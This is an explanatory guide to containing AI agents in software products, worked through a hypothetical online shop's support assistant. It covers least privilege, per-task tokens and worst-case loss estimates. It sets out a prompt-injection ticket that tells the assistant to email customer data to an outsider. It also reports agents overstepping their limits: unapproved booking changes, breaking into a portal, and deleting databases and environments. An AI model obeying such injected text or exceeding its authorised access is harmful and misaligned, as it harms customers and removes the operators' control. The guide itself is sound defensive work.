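# Limiting, shutting off and rolling back AI components in software products

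## Why an AI component needs limits outside the model

An AI component is the part of a software product that uses an AI model, together with the instructions, tools and data connected to it. Some components only write text, such as document summaries. Others take actions, such as issuing refunds, editing records, sending messages and running code. An agent is an AI component that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A company that puts an agent into a product needs containment, meaning measures that keep a failing component from doing damage beyond a set boundary. It also needs ways to stop the agent and reverse its actions. Most of these controls belong in ordinary software around the model.

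### From text to action

A large language model, the kind of AI model inside most agents, takes in text and produces text. It cannot move money or open a database by itself. Engineers surround it with ordinary software, often called a harness, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, describes as the layer that handles planning, tool use and the checking of outputs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the result as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop:

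1. The harness assembles a text for the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and any data the task requires.
2. The model returns a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "refund order 512".
3. Ordinary software carries out the tool call, using whatever access the company gave it.
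4. The harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

A hypothetical online shop holds 200,000 customer records and receives 1,000 support tickets a day. Its support assistant can read orders and customer records, edit orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The model proposes looking up the order, and the order system returns the price and delivery date. The model then proposes a refund, the payment software pays it, and a final tool call emails the customer, all without any employee handling the ticket.

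The payment software issued the refund because the harness holds a key that permits refunds. That step did not establish that this refund was right. But between the second and third steps, the refund was still only a request, which ordinary software could have checked, reduced or discarded.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer security had rules for this kind of situation long before language models. One is least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access its task requires. In their classic 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (page scanned in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). Their main reason was that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".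 The rule is therefore a good fit for software that can go wrong without being attacked.

Saltzer and Schroeder list two other relevant principles on the same page. The first is that access should be denied unless a rule allows it. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should be blocked and may go unnoticed. The second is that the system should check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

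A confused deputy is a program with high access that is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same system directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

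In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the compiler extra permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a particular file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would have had no such token for the billing file to give the compiler.

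The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It works for a customer who may see only her own orders, but its database key gives access to everyone's. If she asks about someone else's order and the model proposes the look-up, the database accepts the key and returns the order.

### Hijacking and overreach

An agent can misuse its access because someone has taken control of it. In prompt injection, text placed in material the model reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a ticket to the shop opens with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, then tells the assistant to look up the fifty most recent customers and email their addresses to an outside account. The model receives the ticket in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. If it does what the ticket says, it uses only tools that the shop gave it on purpose.

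The other failure can happen without an attacker. A customer asks for a jacket that has sold out, and the system prompt tells the assistant to resolve tickets in one reply wherever possible. The assistant finds a jacket reserved in another customer's unshipped order, edits that order to free the jacket, and reports success.

In a similar case in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to an ABC News report highlighted by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the change. In a more serious case in June, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending encountered blocks and then broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Capable models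 evidently overreach too. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, OpenAI later scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorisation.

The US standards institute NIST separates the same two problems in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): attacks through hostile data, and the risk that an uncompromised model causes harm by pursuing the wrong objective. It lists deliberately planted backdoors as a further category. The distinction matters a great deal for finding the cause of an incident but much less for limiting the damage, because either way the order system receives a request to change an order that does not belong to the customer who wrote the ticket. A rule that refuses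 such changes works even if no one knows why the model proposed them, whereas a filter that looks for hostile text would not help in the jacket case.

Access limits do not block an undeserved refund if it goes to the right customer for a permitted amount.

### Why a system prompt is not an access limit

The easiest way to set limits is to write them into the system prompt, such as "never refund more than $100" or "never discuss one customer's order with another." These instructions are worth including because they shape what the assistant does on most tickets. But the model processes them as text along with the rest of its input, and whether it follows them depends on what that input contains. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the same is true of training, because a model trained never to do something will comply only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context.

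They illustrate the problem with a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and lets an attacker through the other 1%. The figure is an example, not a measurement. If each hostile ticket sent to the shop had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would need 69 tickets for a better than even chance of at least one success, and about 300 for a 95% chance. Sixty-nine extra tickets would hardly stand out among 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who rewrites the ticket after each failure should do better.

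If the payment software itself rejects any refund above $100, the same limit applies to the three-hundredth ticket as to the first. Ordinary software has bugs too, and Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that nobody had a complete method for building large systems without security flaws. But engineers can find a bug in a fixed rule, correct it and test the correction. They have no comparable way to prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

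Developers also cannot make models ignore every instruction that arrives inside data, because agents need some of those instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation, for example, changes an agent's behaviour and should do so. Similarly, the shop's assistant has to act when a ticket asks it to send a parcel to a new address. Such a request differs from an attack in who wrote it and how far it reaches, and current agents have trouble establishing who wrote an instruction.

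The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes defence against prompt injection as ongoing work for the companies that make models. It points companies that deploy agents to established, deterministic controls such as least privilege and isolated execution. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness instead.

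### What differs from ordinary software

A programmer who builds a conventional refund form decides in advance what each button does, so a colleague can read the code and list every action the form can take. An agent's sequence of actions is determined only as it runs. The shop knows the five kinds of action its assistant can take, but not which ones it will use on a given ticket or in what order.

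Speed adds to the difficulty. A thousand tickets a day is one every 86 seconds on average, so an employee who reads the log once an hour is about 40 tickets behind at each check. A single bad action can finish much faster. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* describes an agent that wiped the production database of the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds.

Identical requests can also lead to different actions, because models usually generate output with some randomness, and the surrounding text and the state of connected systems change from one run to the next. If the assistant handles a difficult refund correctly in a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it will do so again than the same result from a conventional program. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation, a problem that the government guidance of May 2026 acknowledges.

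### The Five Eyes guidance

That guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries, wrote it: ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US agencies CISA and NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it is the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents and contains more than 100 recommendations.

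The agencies sort the risks into five categories. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented shop.

| Category | What can go wrong | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent holds more access than its task needs, or an attacker uses its identity | The assistant's key opens 200,000 records for a ticket about one customer |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted outside components, stale permission checks or weak separation between systems widen the agent's access | The assistant still relies on a permission that the shop withdrew last week |
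| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or follows an attacker | The assistant grants doubtful refunds because refunds close tickets |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents, tools and data | A stock tool returns false data, and hundreds of customers receive cancellation emails |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions and scattered logs hide the cause of an action | Staff cannot tell whether a refund came from the prompt, the ticket or a tool's output |

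One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the shop example. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up accounts, adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the scheduling component gains access to the account functions, and through them reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

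They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all or could be simplified away. Taken literally, this rules out the support assistant as described, since it reads personal data and pays out money. The shop could begin with an assistant that looks up the status of the ticket writer's own order and drafts a reply for an employee to send. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later advised, in July, that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy and privileges. In its own summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK centre says an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

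Until security practices and standards mature, the six agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the shop, this could mean paying refunds a day later so that staff can still cancel them. The agencies support their advice with hypothetical scenarios and offer no measurements of how much harm each control prevents, so the advice rests only on experienced judgement. A company with a low-value task and a small budget might reasonably use only some of the controls.

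### Old principles, adapted

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked developers, deployers and security researchers how they secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reports their answers. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new kinds of threat and that security worries hold back adoption. They also agreed that the fundamental principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting. The survey covers only people who chose to reply, and it cannot show which adaptations work.

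Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions it needs, has to be adapted for AI agents. The developer of a phone app can declare its permissions before anyone installs it, because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should be able to read it but no longer needs to write. The right permissions change with each request, so nobody can know them in advance. It is still a research problem to work them out automatically from a request in ordinary language when the agent's context may already contain hostile text.

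The shop's assistant is easier to limit than a general-purpose agent because it has only five kinds of action and every ticket comes from an identifiable customer. Engineers can set the outer limits before launch, and ordinary software can then narrow them for each ticket to that customer's orders.

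## Listing what the component can reach and estimating the worst case

Before the shop's engineers can set limits for the assistant, they need a list of what it can already reach. They can use that list to estimate its blast radius, meaning everything it could damage or expose in the worst case.

### What companies know about their agents' access

Many companies hand over authority before they make such a list. In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Three in four had encountered at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen one access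 data it shouldn't have or start an unapproved action.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, although these fail when a model stops following instructions.

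The security vendor Illumio commissioned the survey and sells access limits, so it benefits from a finding that companies neglect them. "Warning sign" also covers events that did no harm. Still, Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara offers a plausible explanation. He says a new agent's permissions are hard to define, so companies plan to tighten them later and rarely do.

A second vendor survey, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), had similar results. Although 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The survey covered only 202 people, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

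### Making the inventory

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every credential, tool, data source, memory store and outgoing channel.
2. Find out what each credential permits at the provider that issued it.
3. Mark each action as read or write, and by impact and reversibility.
4. Name an owner.

A large company may not know which agents it has. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* gives the scale of that problem in its title. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that companies should skip the complete inventory at first and begin with the agent that can reach data they must not lose.

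For the support assistant, the list starts with the database key, the refund key and the email account, followed by the five tools that use them. Its data sources include the tickets, which strangers write. A memory store is text that the component saves and reads again later, so a note from one customer's ticket could appear in another's. Outgoing channels other than email are easy to miss. For example, the refund request described in *refundCreate mutation*, from the documentation for the online-shop platform Shopify, has a setting that sends the customer a notification.

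The list should also cover credentials that the component could find. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026 used a token from a file unrelated to its task, according to the founder's account in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. Credentials left over from old trials belong on the list too. Cequence Security found that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and many of these had left working credentials behind.

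The PocketOS token also shows why the second step matters. The founder had created it to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and did not know it could delete production data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and largely agrees. The token had access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but its token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

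More ordinary permissions can cause the same problem in a shop. Shopify divides access into named scopes, which a merchant grants to a program. Creating a refund requires only `write_orders`, so a token issued for editing orders can also pay out money, even if the team never builds a refund tool. Order scopes normally cover only the last 60 days. The `read_all_orders` scope removes that limit. Shopify's *Access scopes* warns that, despite its name, this scope also lets a program write to older orders if it can already write to recent ones. Shopify's *Manage access scopes* lists draft orders, shipments and abandoned checkouts among the places that contain customer data, although Shopify hides protected fields until the program meets its requirements.

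Engineers should read the provider's description of each credential, then test the credential on a test account, including by attempting actions that should fail. Any action that succeeds belongs in the inventory. They should also look for other ways to get the same result. Shopify's *Create a refund for an item in an order* includes an example of a refund paid as store credit, which a limit on card refunds alone would miss.

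For the third step, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to judge for a new agent, so a team may have to rely mostly on the other two. The support assistant's actions might look like this:

| Action | Type | Worst result of a single call | Can the shop reverse it? |
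|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read | The model sees a stranger's purchases | Yes, if the data has not left the shop |
| Look up a customer record | Read | The model sees a stranger's name and address | Yes, if the data has not left the shop |
| Edit an order | Write | A parcel goes to the wrong person | Only before dispatch |
| Issue a refund | Write | The shop loses $500 | Only before the payment goes out, unless the customer returns it |
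| Send an email | Write | Private data reaches an outsider | No |

Whether an action can be undone may depend on how it is carried out. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. A team that had tested only the dashboard would have wrongly listed the agent's deletions as reversible in its table. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

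Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for security teams, adds some useful columns. It has one row per workflow and sets how independently the AI can act for each kind of action, such as reading data, sending email or deleting records. It also records the harm that remains possible and the events that should reopen the decision. For the shop, those events could include a new tool, a wider scope or a change of model.

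The owner is the person who answers for what the component does. Nandakumara would give that role to the business leader who approved the use, and make the security chief responsible for access limits and for how quickly the company can stop the agent. In the shop, the head of customer support would own the assistant. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Delinea (2026), another security vendor, surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders. A sizeable share of those using AI reported agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left.

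### Calculating the worst case

For actions that cost money, a simple formula gives the maximum loss:

**worst-case loss = actions per minute × largest value per action × minutes until stopped**

If the payment software accepts 60 refunds a minute from the assistant, each up to $500, and the shop needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the worst-case loss is 60 × $500 × 30 = $900,000. The estimate has to use the highest rate the software allows, rather than the much lower rate of normal traffic, because a single hostile ticket could set off a long run of refunds.

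A limit of $50 per refund reduces the loss to $90,000. If the payment software also stops after 100 refunds a day unless an employee approves more, the worst case is $5,000 a day. An assistant working at full speed would use up that allowance in 100 seconds, after which genuine customers would have to wait for an employee. The count must cover the whole shop, because if ten copies of the assistant each have their own allowance, the worst case is $50,000 a day.

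Thirty minutes may be optimistic. In the Cequence Security survey, only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 600 security chiefs surveyed by the vendor Trellix put the time to detect an insider incident at about seven hours and the time to respond at another eight. Employees caused most of those incidents, so the figures are only a rough guide to agents.

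At $30,000 a minute, fifteen hours would cost $27 million. The shop would probably run out of refundable orders or money first, in which case the worst case is that smaller total. With the daily cap, the same fifteen hours would cost $5,000, or $10,000 if they ran past midnight. The cap is valuable partly because the shop no longer depends on reacting quickly. A later section covers what the 30 minutes consist of and how to shorten them.

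The same calculation gives the number of customer records exposed, up to the total that the credential can open. At 60 look-ups a minute and one record per look-up, half an hour exposes 1,800 records, and exposing all 200,000 would take about 56 hours. If one query can return 1,000 records, the whole database is exposed in under four minutes. If the order system accepts only look-ups for the customer who wrote the ticket, the worst case for that ticket is one record, however long the fault lasts.

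The formula does not measure how likely the worst case is, and it is least useful when one action can do all the damage. For a command that deletes a database, speed and reaction time hardly matter, and the largest value per action is the value of everything in the database.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

An inventory that rates actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Reading customer records is fairly safe if the results stay inside the shop, as is sending email if the assistant has no access to private information. An assistant that can do both can leak the records, particularly when it also reads text from strangers.

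Permissions can combine across agents too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. In the Delinea survey, only 46% of companies continuously monitored the access that builds up across applications.

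*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such combinations before deployment. "Least autonomy" extends least privilege to include what an agent might achieve through other agents it can influence.

The method begins with a tree of the company, which branches into divisions, departments and individual resources such as files or queues. Two resources are far apart if only a high-level unit contains both. Parisel measures the distance between them as

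**distance = s × 2^−(2D + 1)**

where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and s is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, at depth 1, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Sensitive resources in different divisions have only the company in common, and their distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. An action takes the position of the resource it touches.

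The next step is to map which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The company draws an arrow between them when the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold it has chosen. An agent's effective reach includes its own actions and those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows.

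A set of agents passes if no agent's effective reach exceeds a fixed limit, the company has authorised every arrow, and no two agents fail a "collusion" test. Two agents can fail this test without any intent to collude. They fail if one holds an approval power that unlocks the other's access and either can influence the other, or if their connection brings together areas that the company wants to keep apart.

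Parisel applies this to ten invented agents with a budget of 0.50. Two pairs fail the collusion test, although each of the four agents has a reach of only about 0.22 and would pass a review of its budget alone. In one pair, the first agent can write to a queue that authorises signing, and that authorisation unlocks a release document for the second. In the other, an agent that requests a release also writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request.

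Parisel designed the example to produce these failures and did not test the method on a real company's permissions, so the method's rates of false alarms and missed dangers are unknown. The distance measure treats reading a file the same as deleting it, and the sensitivity labels leave out financial loss, so the table of impact and reversibility is still necessary.

The threshold can hide problems in a small company. Suppose the shop splits its assistant in two: a support agent marks returns as approved, and a refund agent pays for every return marked that way. The support agent cannot pay anyone and the refund agent never reads a customer's message, but a persuasive ticket can still lead to a payment. If both agents work only within one department, the threshold in Parisel's example is too high to draw an arrow between them, so the collusion test skips the pair. A shop with a handful of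 agents would do better to set the threshold at zero and examine every pair that shares a record or a message channel, since even five agents make only ten pairs.

### Deciding to let it only draft, or not to use it

The team can then compare the worst case with what the agent saves. Suppose 100 tickets a day end in a refund, and an employee who costs $30 an hour needs two minutes to check and pay each one. Full automation would save $100 a day. A $900,000 loss would wipe out almost 25 years of savings, while a $5,000 loss under the caps would wipe out 50 days. The shop might reasonably accept the second risk and refuse the first.

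After the inventory, the team might also decide not to use an agent. If most tickets are from customers asking where a parcel is, they could use a tracking page instead, which needs neither a model nor a refund key. The team should record the decision and the reasons for it, so that nobody later connects an agent without reading them.

A middle option is for the assistant to draft the reply and propose the refund, while an employee sends the reply and pays the refund. This kind of partial autonomy is common. In the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's 82% figure, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously. An assistant limited to drafting has no refund key or email account, but it still needs to read customer data. If its database key still opens all 200,000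 records, a draft can contain another customer's address, and the employee has to notice it before sending. A later section covers which actions need approval.

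## Giving the component its own identity and short-lived credentials

Before the shop can limit the support assistant to one customer's records, it has to decide whose identity the assistant uses when it connects to other systems.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's password or signed-in session. Other systems then record the agent's actions as that person's. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls this common, both among people who hand over their passwords and among companies that run agents under an employee's local account.

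A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. If several programs share one, it needs every permission that any of them might use.

An agent can also have its own identity, with access limited to what the user, the agent and the task all permit. Suppose a customer asks about order 512. She may see her own orders, the agent may read orders but not supplier contracts, and the task concerns only order 512, so the agent can read only that order.

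| Arrangement | Access | Accountability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user access | Everything the user can reach | Logs show the user's name, whether or not she acted | Usually locks out the user too |
| Shared service account | Everything any program on the account needs | Logs show the account, but not which program or user | Stops every program on the account |
| Own identity, narrowed for each task | Only the overlap | Logs can show both the agent and the user | Stops only the agent |

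If the assistant could do only what both it and the customer are permitted to do, it could never issue a refund, because customers cannot pay themselves. The shop can instead let customers request refunds on their own orders and give the assistant permission to make the payment. The payment software then checks both permissions. Tymshare's compiler could not keep the user's authority separate from its own in this way.

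Giving an assistant its own account makes its actions easier to trace, but if that account can still access every record, the assistant can do as much damage as before.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was working inside Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engineers had allowed it to make certain changes, the Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

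Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It said any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it.

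The newspaper reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false, although it had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of the December interruption but not much about the access involved. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. If so, Kiro received the engineer's excess access automatically. A person could have deleted the same environment by mistake, as Amazon says, but if Kiro had had its own identity without permission to delete live environments, its deletion would have failed even with the engineer's role misconfigured.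 Someone could have misconfigured Kiro's role too, but then the deletion would have required two mistakes.

Amazon also said Kiro requests authorisation by default. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. According to the report, they had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Afterwards AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Peer review can catch a bad deletion by a person or an agent, so introducing it does not settle the dispute about the cause.

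### Whether an agent should hold all of its user's access

Treating an agent as an extension of its user has advantages. The company maintains one set of permissions, and the agent does not get stuck halfway through a task for lack of access to a file. Responsibility also appears to rest with the person who started the agent. NIST acknowledged in an August post that the arrangement is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally.

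The alternative is also hard to specify. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, but does not offer an answer.

Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, takes the opposite view in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. He wants companies to treat agents as lower-trust identities that do not inherit all of their users' access. He argues that an agent may reach its goal in a way nobody considered when granting the user's permissions, and may use connections the user never meant to involve. One agent may also work for several employees with different permissions. Immuta benefits if companies restrict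 agents, but the reported events at AWS fit his description.

Responsibility is the weakest argument for full access. If the agent acts under the employee's name, the company cannot show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file, and NIST warns that this matters particularly for financial transactions and health information. Convenience is a better argument, because people work around controls that slow them down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), warns that burdensome approval procedures lead employees to create agents without telling anyone. It recommends making registration and narrow credentials easier to get than the unofficial alternative.

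A company could reasonably give an agent much of its user's read access within one project, but withhold permission to delete, pay or share externally. It would still need to check for dangerous combinations of permissions. In the shop, a customer can access only her own account, so giving the assistant her full access would expose little. Limiting the assistant's access matters more when a support manager who can open every record asks it to summarise one complaint.

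### One delegated request, step by step

Before websites could use tokens to get a user's data from another service, they often asked for her password to that service and logged in as her. IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, says this let them take any data they considered necessary. An AI agent that logs in with a user's password has the same access.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard, instead lets a program act for a user with a token that carries limited permissions. An extension called token exchange lets the program trade one token for another that suits a particular task or system. In the shop, a request could work as follows:

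1. The customer signs in. The shop's identity service issues a token that represents her and covers her account.
2. She asks where order 512 is. The harness proves the assistant's own identity to the identity service, presents her token and asks for one that permits reading that order.
3. The identity service checks that the order is hers, that the assistant may read orders and that the task calls for a look-up. It issues a token that works only with the order system, identifies both the customer and the assistant, and expires in 15 minutes.
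4. The model proposes the look-up. The harness attaches the token to the request without ever putting it into the model's text.
5. The order system checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended recipient and permissions, then returns order 512. If hostile text had led the model to ask for another customer's order, the order system would refuse.
6. The token expires. If the customer later wants a refund, the harness has to obtain a different token.

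Most of the protection comes from the third step, and the shop has to supply the rules for it. The token exchange standard allows the identity service to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. If the service copies all the customer's permissions into the new token, the exchange doesn't reduce access.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are also too coarse for this example. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as `files.read` does not specify which documents the user meant or when the task ends. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details such as the order number, but someone still has to translate an ordinary-language request into those details. In the shop, software can take the order number from the web page where the customer opened the ticket, which is safer than relying on the model to supply it.

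The fifth step must happen in every system that the assistant uses. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance advises that tools and services recheck identity, role and scope on each call instead of trusting the software that coordinates the agent. Otherwise, an attacker only needs to find one tool that relies on an earlier check.

The procedure assumes the customer has signed in, but many support tickets arrive by email, and a sender can fake an address. For these tickets, the assistant could reply with general information and a link to sign in. If it looked up orders by the sender's address, a stranger could obtain a narrow, short-lived and correctly signed token for someone else's order.

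### Temporary permissions

Microsoft's July guidance also covers permissions that an agent needs only occasionally. It recommends giving each agent a stable identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. Creating a new identity for every task would make agents harder to manage. Instead, the agent has a minimal role by default, gets more access temporarily for particular tasks, and automatically returns to the minimal role when the work is done.

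The support assistant's permanent role might let it read only the delivery status of orders. When a ticket involves a broken lamp, the identity service could grant a five-minute permission to refund that order up to $40. The service should base this decision on facts from outside the model, such as the amount paid and whether the shop has already refunded the order. If it grants every request, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can get the permission too.

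The assistant needs a credential before it can request one. Surapani and colleagues suggest that this first credential prove only which program is running, and that the identity service grant permission to act after checking the user, the rules and the proposed call. An attacker who stole only the first credential could not use it to pay a refund.

Microsoft describes how an agent's access grows when nobody plans it. A team gives the agent a broad read role because the first use seems harmless. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds broad write permission and never reviews the result. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, each limited to a single task, and extra approval for deletions and exports. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent.

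Microsoft advises companies to list their agent identities, remove broad roles and introduce narrower ones over the next 30 to 90 days, before they deploy more agents. Microsoft sells identity products, and its guidance doesn't measure how well these steps work. But most of the advice is ordinary access management, and a company could follow it with other vendors' tools.

An identity also needs maintenance after launch. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for it: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended assistant cannot act, but the shop keeps its records and can investigate. Surapani and colleagues would also require new approval when an agent gains a tool.

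### Narrowing access for sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the support assistant asks a sub-agent to translate a complaint from Polish, the translator needs the text of the complaint but no access to orders. Scott argues that an agent should not be able to pass on all its permissions just because it passes on a task.

Information about the original request is often lost as one component calls another. Surapani and colleagues describe a sub-agent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the call came from a genuine company program, but cannot determine whose request it serves or what limits applied.

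One solution is a kind of token called a macaroon. Before passing a macaroon on, any holder can add restrictions, such as a shorter expiry time or a single permitted order, but cannot remove existing ones. The assistant could therefore prepare a narrower token for a sub-agent without contacting the identity service. This works only if the receiving system understands and enforces the added restrictions.

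Another approach is to use transaction tokens, which carry the context of one request through a chain of services. An early IETF draft, *Txn-Tokens* (2024), expected them to last for minutes, for example five. A service in the chain can request a replacement token with more context, but the draft calls for caution in granting these, since careless replacements would defeat the purpose of the original token.

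### Why a revoked token may keep working

A system that receives a token can query the identity service to check that the token is still valid, or it can verify the token's digital signature and expiry time locally. Checking locally is faster and keeps working if the identity service goes down. But revoking a token doesn't invalidate its signature, so a system that checks only locally will accept a revoked token until it expires. Packt's *Managing tokens* describes this problem in Keycloak, a widely used identity server, where applications may accept a token after the user's session has ended.

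The shop could use both methods. For look-ups, it could have the order system check tokens locally and accept that a revoked token might work for a few more minutes. The payment software could check with the identity service before every refund. With 100 refunds a day, the extra requests would hardly matter.

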